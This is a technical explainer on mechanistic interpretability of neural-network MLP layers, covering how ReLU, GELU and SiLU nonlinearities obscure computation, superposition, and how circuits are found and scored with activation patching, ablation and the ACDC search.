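# Recovering circuits in standard neural networks with elementwise nonlinearities

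## Multilayer perceptrons, activation functions and circuits

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple kind of neural network that multiplies a vector of input numbers by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Training sets the entries of both matrices. MLPs are much older than today's large language models, but they contain about two thirds of those models' parameters, according to Sharkey (2023) in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*.

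Engineers know exactly what arithmetic such a network performs and can print out every weight, but they mostly cannot explain why that arithmetic yields a plural verb after a plural noun. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour, and how. This is hard to work out in standard MLPs. Sharkey attributes much of the difficulty to the nonlinear function in the middle, which helps the network perform well but makes it impossible to analyse with ordinary linear algebra. So it also makes sense to ask whether a different architecture would be easier to explain, and what drawbacks it would have.

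### The layer and its nonlinearity

In symbols, an MLP computes

y = W_out σ(W_in x + b)

Here x is the input vector, W_in and W_out are the weight matrices, b is a vector of constants (the bias), and σ is the nonlinear function. Some versions include a second bias at the end, which adds the same vector to every output and matters little for what follows.

The formula is easier to use when split up by neuron. Write w_i for row i of W_in and u_i for column i of W_out. Then

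h_i = σ(w_i · x + b_i)  and  y = h_1 u_1 + h_2 u_2 + … + h_n u_n

Each h_i is a hidden neuron, a single number measured after the nonlinearity and before the second matrix. Its input weights w_i determine which inputs make it large, and its output weights u_i give the direction it adds to the output. The neuron's pre-activation is the number inside the brackets, before σ acts on it.

Without σ, a single linear map could replace the whole network, because W_out times W_in is just another matrix. If σ sets negative values to zero, two neurons with input weights 1 and −1 are enough to compute the absolute value of x, which no linear map can do. The output is the sum of their activations.

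Setting negative values to zero is the oldest of the three functions that matter here, the rectified linear unit:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is z times its own sigmoid

The other two are smooth variants of ReLU. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives GELU as the average output of a random switch that passes the input z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing et al., 2017) defines SiLU, which many papers call Swish. ReLU, GELU and SiLU nearly agree for an input of 3, giving 3, 2.996 and 2.86. For an input of −1, they give 0, −0.16 and −0.27. As its input becomes more negative, SiLU dips to about −0.28 and then climbs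 back towards zero, so unlike ReLU, its output sometimes falls as its input rises.

A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to y, so an analyst can ignore it for that input. GELU and SiLU dip below zero for negative pre-activations, so their neurons almost never output exactly zero, and the analyst has to decide how small a value must be to ignore it. All three functions are elementwise, meaning that each neuron's value depends only on its own pre-activation.

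### The MLP inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. That vector, the residual stream, then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Following the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

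r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of an attention block and m(i) the output of an MLP. Attention moves information between token positions, for instance from a subject to the place where its verb will go. The MLP works on each position alone. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

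Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the final vector is a sum of contributions, because every block adds to the same stream. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that they treat as approximately linear for a fixed input. The MLP's output is also a sum over neurons, so one can split the final vector further into contributions from single neurons. Each of these contributions captures only the neuron's direct effect. Later layers take the whole sum as their input, so a neuron in layer 3 may matter mostly for what it changes in layer 20.

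Most current models do not use the plain MLP. They use a gated linear unit (GLU), which multiplies two linear maps of the input, and the usual version is SwiGLU:

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and W_down takes the place of W_out. A hidden neuron is now one coordinate of the product, again measured just before the last matrix. Its value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, since the factor from W_up can have either sign. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as models built this way. One exception is NVIDIA's model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which uses the square of ReLU.

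The original case for gating was empirical. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared different MLP layers in the same 12-layer transformer. A GLU has three matrices and a plain MLP has two, so he cut the GLU's hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal. On held-out text, the ReLU version reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.677, and SwiGLU reached 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence". Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since proposed an explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. In their analysis of two-layer networks, gating makes training converge faster, while their experiments found little change in the gap between training error and test error.

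SwiGLU applies an elementwise function to one of its two factors, which is important for interpretability. Without this function, SwiGLU would be a bilinear layer, whose outputs are quadratic functions of the input and much easier to analyse.

### Circuits, nodes and edges

To explain a network's behaviour in terms of its parts, researchers describe its computation as a graph. The nodes are units of computation, and an edge from one node to another means the first node's output feeds into the second. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

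The definition doesn't specify what a node is. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), this depends partly on the architecture and partly on the level of detail the user picks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats "circuit" as an operational term, since the subgraph one finds also varies with how one selects edges and measures success. It is therefore safer to speak of a circuit for some behaviour, found by a particular method, than of *the* circuit.

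The coarsest common choice is to treat whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, which keeps the graph small. In one experiment with *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, the graph had 528 nodes at this level and 1,179,648 at the level of neurons. But *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that attention heads often mix unrelated functions and that a sparse subset of neurons may carry a behaviour. Finding that the MLP in layer 12 matters, for example, doesn't identify which of its thousands of neurons are responsible.

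Using single neurons as nodes is the natural next step, because they are already part of the architecture and require no extra training. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons.

Many researchers have therefore turned to learned features. They train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a very large set, in the hope that each unit will have one meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a graph of learned features may be more meaningful, but that it depends more on the procedure that produced its nodes and should be treated as a hypothesis about the computation. This approach can also require training many autoencoders. *How Much Do Circuits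 Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five language models but used learned features only in Gemma 2 2B, because the other four would have required 108 new autoencoders, one for every layer. In Gemma, feature circuits were more consistent than neuron circuits on five of six tasks, but far less consistent than circuits made of whole heads and blocks.

The smallest unit is a single weight, one entry of W_in or W_out. An ordinary network has billions of weights, nearly all nonzero, so using single weights as units is practical only when training has forced most of them to zero.

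Edges also need careful testing. A researcher may find a few important edges but then test the circuit with every outgoing edge of every node involved. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this loose test with a strict one that keeps only the selected edges, in five small language models. The loose test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When the gap is that large, the accuracy depends more on the edges the search did not select than on those it did.

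### Scoring a circuit

Take the prompt "The parents", which a model should continue with "are" and not "is". Arora and colleagues study this kind of subject-verb agreement and measure it by the logit difference:

m = logit("are") − logit("is")

The softmax divides both words' exponentiated logits by the same total, so m equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 2 makes "are" about 7.4 times as likely as "is". Anything in the network that raises both logits by the same amount cancels out, so m measures the choice between singular and plural separately from the general tendency to produce a verb at this point. The prompt also has a counterfactual partner, "The parent", for which the correct answer is "is".

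To test a circuit C, one ablates everything outside it and runs the model. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation, which fixes each ablated node at its average value over a dataset. The node then still has a typical value, but it carries no information about whether this particular subject is plural. Write m(M) for the average logit difference of the full model, m(C) for the average when only the circuit works normally, m(C̄) for the average when the circuit itself is ablated and the rest works normally, and m(∅) for the average when every node is ablated. Then

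Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is slightly misleading, because a low score means that the circuit is complete.

In an invented example, the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0, and ablating everything reduces it to 0.5. A circuit on its own gives 3.6, so its faithfulness is (3.6 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) ≈ 0.89. Ablating only that circuit gives 0.8, so its completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) ≈ 0.09. This is a good circuit because it reproduces most of the model's behaviour on its own, and little of that behaviour remains without it.

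A circuit can do well on one score and badly on the other. If the model contains two separate groups of neurons that can each make the verb agree, a circuit with only the first group may be perfectly faithful. But the second group still produces "are" after the circuit is ablated, so the completeness score stays high, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Faithfulness rises above 1 when the ablated parts had been suppressing the behaviour, and it can also fall below 0. In a test with *CircuitKIT*, one neuron-level circuit scored −0.35 on a similar ratio. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the logit difference was −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the intact model, so the circuit alone favoured the wrong answer. Because both formulas use averages, a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others can still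 score close to 1.

The whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit of itself, so the scores are meaningful only alongside the circuit's size, which depends on the choice of node. Arora and colleagues searched for agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has SwiGLU layers, using four sentence templates. Some were harder than "The parents". In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb has to agree with the singular "athlete" although the plural "managers" is closer. For each template, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find the circuit and 40 others to test it.

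Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times larger when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output as nodes than when they used the hidden neurons, which come one matrix multiplication earlier. They hypothesize that the elementwise nonlinearity makes the hidden neurons a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out, and that the output has no such basis. With a better method for ranking the neurons, about 200 of them, a tiny part of the model, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. But they concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

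## How elementwise nonlinearities hide the computation

### One matrix or many

If an MLP had no nonlinearity, each entry of the matrix W_out W_in would give the total effect of one input coordinate on one output coordinate, summed over all hidden neurons. These entries would be the same for every input, so the matrix would describe the layer's entire behaviour.

With a ReLU between the layers, that table can be badly misleading. The two-neuron network for the absolute value of x has input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. Only one neuron is active at a time, so the slope is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The product adds the two slopes as if both neurons were active, giving 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which wrongly implies that the output doesn't depend on x.

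The same thing happens in larger layers. Sharkey writes the effect of ReLU as multiplying the pre-activations by a vector of ones and zeros. Placing that vector on the diagonal of a matrix D(x) gives

y = W_out D(x) (W_in x + b)

For any fixed pattern of active neurons, a ReLU MLP layer computes a linear map plus a constant. The map's matrix is the sum of u_i w_iᵀ over the active neurons, where w_i and u_i are neuron i's input and output weights. A different pattern includes different terms, which gives a different matrix. The weights determine all of these matrices, but which one applies also depends on the input x.

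Sharkey considers this circular, because you have to run the input through the layer to find out which neurons are active. This slightly overstates the problem for a single layer, because neuron i is active exactly when w_i · x + b_i > 0, a condition that can be read from the weights. But a layer has thousands of these conditions, and there is no short summary of the activation patterns they produce together.

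*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) describes the patterns geometrically. Each neuron cuts the input space in two along a flat boundary, and together the boundaries divide the space into regions called polytopes, each with its own linear map. Not every pattern is possible. For example, ten neurons with two inputs have 1,024 conceivable patterns but create at most 56 regions. A realistic network still has an astronomical number of regions. Crossing one boundary switches one neuron, which changes the map by a single term, so Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to behave similarly.

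The regions also complicate the idea that a direction in activation space has a fixed meaning. Scaling up a layer's activations keeps their direction but can push later neurons across their thresholds. When Black and colleagues did this in a classifier given an image of a cougar, its prediction changed to cheetah.

GELU and SiLU multiply each pre-activation by a number that varies smoothly, so the effective matrix shifts slightly with every change in the input instead of staying fixed within sharply bounded regions.

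Describing a network's computation takes more parameters as nonlinear layers are added. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that any number k of m × m linear maps collapses into one matrix with m² parameters, whereas with ReLUs between the maps, the description needs about km² parameters. For ten maps of width 1,000, that is ten million parameters instead of one million. This argument applies to networks in general, and a particular trained network may still have a short description. Yip and colleagues found one for a ReLU layer that helps to perform modular addition.

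### How inputs interact

A single neuron is enough to show how a threshold hides an interaction. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, note that for inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes the logical AND. So does the product x1·x2, but the two functions differ elsewhere:

| x1, x2 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
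| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | 4 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1. Setting either input to zero reduces it to 0, so each input has an effect of 1 and the effects sum to 2, twice the output. Starting from (0, 0), changing either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, so the effects sum to 0. Both measurements are correct, but the output depends on the combination of inputs, which one score per input cannot capture.

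The product gives the same measurements at these points, so it has the same interaction, but its formula shows the interaction explicitly as the coefficient 1 on x1·x2. A bilinear layer stores all such coefficients in its interaction matrices. The ReLU neuron has no such coefficient. Near (1, 1) it computes x1 + x2 − 1, which looks like plain addition, and the AND comes entirely from the threshold. If both inputs always stayed above 0.5, the neuron would never switch off and would just do addition, with the same weights. Determining what the neuron computes therefore requires knowing the range of its inputs as well as its weights.

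A third input adds another kind of interaction. For binary inputs,

ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) = x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3 − x1·x2·x3

The three weights of 1 and the bias of −1 produce three pairwise terms and a three-way term. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) says that nonlinear activations typically create interactions of all orders. A neuron in a language model has thousands of inputs, so it can have far more interaction terms than this example.

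### Neurons as natural units

The nonlinearity also helps the analyst, because without it the hidden coordinates would be arbitrary. In a purely linear layer, one can multiply the hidden vector by any invertible matrix M and the next weight matrix by M⁻¹, and the network will compute the same function with different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses this argument to explain why it makes no sense to ask what one coordinate of such a layer means.

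ReLU rules out nearly all of these changes of basis. It maps the hidden vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). But if one first rotates the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result keeps the −1 that ReLU would otherwise have set to 0, so the rotated network computes a different function. One can still reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, but neither change mixes neurons. The neurons therefore form a privileged basis, which gives an analyst a definite list of units to start from.

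Pearce and colleagues consider the privileged basis an obstacle because it prevents them from rewriting the layer in terms of more meaningful directions. This matters less if the neurons are themselves meaningful, but Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that they are. In their small networks with a hidden ReLU layer, many neurons represented a single feature (a property of the input) when features were often active, but neurons represented several features at once when features were rarely active.

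### Storing more features than neurons

In superposition, a network stores several features in fewer numbers, and a ReLU can help recover them. For example, a network can store two nonnegative features, f1 and f2, as the single number h = f1 − f2. If only one feature is active, ReLU(h) recovers f1 and ReLU(−h) recovers f2. If both equal 1, then h = 0 and neither can be recovered, but if each is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on only about 1 in 10,000. As the features become rarer, the ReLU readout recovers nearly all of their variance, while the best linear readout recovers half, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026).

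With more dimensions, a network can give each feature a direction that is nearly orthogonal to the others. An active feature then looks like slight activity in many other features, an effect called interference. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove this interference as long as it is small.

Black and colleagues show a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Superposition could explain such "polysemantic" neurons, but their existence is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could give every feature its own orthogonal direction and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions don't line up with the neurons. They add that researchers have not measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in trained models.

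### Computing with shared neurons

To study how networks compute new features rather than just store them, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing an absolute value normally takes two neurons, so the network could handle only 20 features if features didn't share neurons. When the features were sparse enough, it computed the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

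Part of the method is known for one such network. A neuron might have input weights 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but a spurious 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and only a spurious ¼ to the first. Nearly all the interference therefore falls on the second output. Another neuron pushes that output far below zero whenever the first feature would disturb it, and a final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

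Hänni and colleagues designed a more general scheme for computing the AND of every pair of features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In their scheme, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, like the three-input neuron above, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B gives a readout of "A and B". If both features are active, all of these neurons are too. If A is active with a third feature C but not B, only the few neurons that also read C are active, and the average stays close to zero.

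They proved that, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error ε, the number of neurons needs to grow only as (log m)⁸/ε², where m is the number of features. The number of pairs grows much faster, but the advantage appears only when m is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. With an error of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. The theorem is therefore better taken as evidence that sharing is possible in principle than as an estimate for real models.

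Other results separate the resources needed for storage from those needed for computation. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide a randomly encoded vector must be for every pairwise AND to be readable from it. For 20 active features out of a million, their leading-order formula gives only about 3,200 dimensions. But it allows a separate readout unit for each of the half-trillion pairs, so it gives little indication of how many neurons the ANDs can share.

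*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) bounds how many pairwise ANDs a network can compute by counting bits. If an architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of N pairwise ANDs, given suitable weights, then the weights must encode the order, which takes about N log N bits. A network with a fixed number of n × n matrices, at fixed precision, holds only about n² bits, so N can be at most roughly n²/log n. By comparison, n neurons can store a number of sparse features that is exponential in n. Shi and colleagues note that the limit applies to the whole family of lists, and a network for one particular list might be smaller.

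A linear readout that finds "A and B" in a hidden layer is weak evidence that training built a circuit for it, or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained on the AND task showed much the same pattern of readouts when its first layer was frozen at random values.

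### Whether training finds such solutions

In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed a toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions of sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended effect of the design. The network embedded its inputs along random directions that were not quite orthogonal, and a connection around the MLP carried the resulting interference between inputs to the output. This effectively made the training target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. The advantage disappeared when they set M to zero. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage immediately when they continued training it without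 the mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the problematic connection. Under the usual squared error, the network still learned only half the functions. When they switched to the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily relative to many small ones, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was 28 times lower than that of the solution that computed only half of them.

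Each feature in this network used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The set of neurons identified the feature. Moving one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons switched the largest output to the second feature in every pair tested. The solution was only approximate, and its outputs rose with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, which limited the leakage into features that should have been inactive.

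This is good evidence that training can produce shared computation, at least in a one-layer network with about two active inputs at a time. It is less clear how often training does so elsewhere, since the result depended on the loss. Elhage and colleagues did find sharing with squared error. The difference may be partly because their network had a final ReLU to remove negative interference and this one does not.

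### Why one neuron can belong to several circuits

If a circuit is the set of neurons that computes one feature's ReLU, then every neuron in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network belongs to at least ten circuits. A typical circuit has five or six neurons, so ablating one neuron slightly damages many functions without destroying any. An analyst who tests the neuron only on inputs for a single feature will see only its role in that feature's circuit.

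The same could happen in a language model. Black and colleagues show a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired". A study of list punctuation might correctly include this neuron in a circuit, but calling it "the list neuron" would leave out its response to adjectives.

Sharing also makes the connections between features hard to read. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study the effective weight from one feature to another, which they compute by following the network's weights between the two features' directions. Because the directions overlap, many of these weights are nonzero only by accident. When the researchers trained a second toy network from a different random start, only the useful weights came out similar.

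In more realistic examples, useful and accidental weights overlap in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate them. One could ablate each weight and measure the change in loss, but ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs, too many to test individually. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding these accidental weights was a main reason for their work on attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on a single prompt.

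## Activation patching: finding circuits by intervention

Since one neuron can serve many functions, and many weights between features may be accidental, researchers usually look for circuits by experiment. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with its value on another input and measure how the output changes.

### One experiment, step by step

The agreement prompts from earlier can serve again. The clean prompt is "The parents", the corrupted prompt is "The parent", and the metric is again the logit difference m. To test the hidden neurons of one MLP layer at the last token:

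1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite the chosen neurons with the values saved from the other. All later layers recompute from the altered values.
4. Compare m in this patched run with m in the first two runs.

For example, m might be 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. If copying the neurons' clean values into the corrupted run raises m to 1, the patch has restored (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5 of the difference.

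Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the clean values are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests are not symmetric, so a component can matter in one and not in the other.

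The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds where the model stores the language. Patching doesn't reveal components that do the same thing on both prompts. For example, components that predict a verb, whether singular or plural, could be essential and still show no effect when patching between "The parents" and "The parent".

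Researchers generally trust the logit difference more than other metrics. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But the logit difference can mislead too. The corrupted model gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model can shrink this gap and look like a partial recovery.

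Each component needs its own patched run, so large sweeps are slow. In *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), scoring all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B this way took up to 97 minutes per task. The model also has 458,752 hidden neurons at every token position, and testing each of them once at the same rate would take about a month.

### Choosing the replacement value

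Ablation also replaces activations, but its aim is to remove a component's information. Three versions are common:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses its value from another prompt, so noising with a matched corrupted prompt is one form of it.

Suppose a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest. Zero ablation sets it to its usual value, mean ablation sets it to 1, which it never outputs, and resampling sets it to either 0 or 10. For most other activations, zero has no special meaning. Resampling uses values that the model produces, but mixing values from two prompts can still create combinations that never occur in the model otherwise.

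Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much this choice matters. They edited published circuits to create many variants of equal size, and scored the faithfulness of each by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked which variants gave the model's answers on new prompts. In the greater-than task, a model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On this task, the worse of two variants had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation.

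This comparison favours resampling somewhat, because the test on new prompts also used resampling. Zero ablation was also not always the worst choice. It did better than mean ablation on indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its variants, the score ranked the wrong circuit higher in 33.9% of pairs with mean ablation and 3.9% with zero ablation. The choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, so *CircuitKIT* reports results for several ablations.

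### Redundancy and joint effects

Suppose that two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. A later layer could combine them in either of these ways:

OR: h1 + h2 − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

AND: ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

| Run | h1, h2 | OR output | AND output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with h1 noised | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with h1 denoised | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
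| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR network, noising either neuron alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to produce the output. Denoising either neuron restores the full output. The AND network uses the same formula as the earlier single-neuron example. Noising either of its neurons alone removes the output, and denoising either alone restores none of it.

Noising h1 and denoising h2 create the same state, with h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. They lead to different conclusions only because we compare this state with the clean run when noising and with the corrupted run when denoising.

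Noising one neuron at a time in the OR network would suggest that neither matters, but noising both reduces the output from 1 to 0. Using both noising and denoising solves the problem for these two networks, but not in general. If the output is (h1 AND h2) OR (h3 AND h4), noising any one neuron leaves the other pair intact, and denoising any one neuron completes neither pair, so both tests miss all four neurons.

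*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single patches can miss. Let x and y be the amounts by which two activations differ from their values in the starting run. A cubic polynomial in x and y has ten terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) are zero unless both activations change. Patching one activation at a time therefore cannot detect 30% of the possible terms. With five activations, the share is 71.4%. These percentages are based on the number of possible terms, not on how large the terms are in a trained model.

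Redundancy does occur in trained models. In GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output in the IOI task. They also found backup heads that take over when the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each group separately and measured an effect of only 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. This ranking is misleading because the backups had compensated for the loss of the name movers. When the researchers allowed for this, partly by holding some later components at their clean values, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

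Backup components usually compensate for only part of the lost effect, so patching rarely misses a component entirely, even one with strong backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Patching connections, and the ACDC search

Patching a neuron changes the input to everything that depends on it, so the result doesn't show how the effect reached the output. Neuron A might act through neuron B, or it might act directly while B merely amplifies the signal. Path patching separates these cases by changing A's value only in B's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, this means subtracting A's clean contribution from B's input and adding A's corrupted contribution, leaving every other component's input alone. B's new output then flows through the rest of the network.

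Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the benefit of path patching with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects both words, but this does not show how the words reached it. Path patching shows that it is enough to restore the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron.

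The number of connections, or edges, grows roughly with the square of the number of components. If the components are attention heads and MLP blocks, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges and the larger Gemma 2 2B has over 79,000 (Sun, 2025, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*). If they are single hidden neurons, GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers per token position.

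Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries the incoming edges one by one:

1. Replace the value that passes along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Run the model and measure the KL divergence, which is zero when the output probabilities match the full model's and grows as they diverge.
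3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.

The search takes about one forward pass per edge for each prompt, or about 3.2 million passes for GPT-2 small with 100 prompts.

ACDC is greedy: it never reconsiders an edge it has removed. In the OR network, removing the edge from h1 leaves the output unchanged, so ACDC removes it. Removing the edge from h2 would then change the output, so that edge stays. The resulting circuit is faithful but omits half of the mechanism, and testing h2 first would have kept the edge from h1 instead. Conmy and colleagues found one task in which the order of the tests affected the result. A later section covers whether a recovered circuit is unique.

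On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, however, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation. It also tended to miss components that work against the correct answer, and found those in the IOI circuit only with very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues add that the manually identified circuits they used for comparison probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

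### Factual recall and the greater-than circuit

The best-known use of patching on MLPs concerns factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied about 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored clean activations at one place at a time. They called this form of denoising causal tracing.

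The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, across about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token. They also built an editing method, ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting the output weights of one of these MLPs.

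The evidence is less precise than it looks, because restoring ten layers at once doesn't show which of them matters. The method also depends heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still produce the right answer, so there is nothing to restore.

Successful editing also gives the localisation little support. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and found that edits mostly did not work better where causal tracing had found a larger effect. The choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results explained almost nothing more. Even in the editing variant most favourable to tracing, adding them increased the variation explained by only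 about 3 percentage points.

This doesn't refute the claim that middle-layer MLPs help recall facts. Tracing tests whether a clean activation can restore an answer, which is different from testing whether new weights can impose another one. An edit can override information from elsewhere in the model, so it may succeed even at a layer that plays little part in normal recall. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact at that layer.

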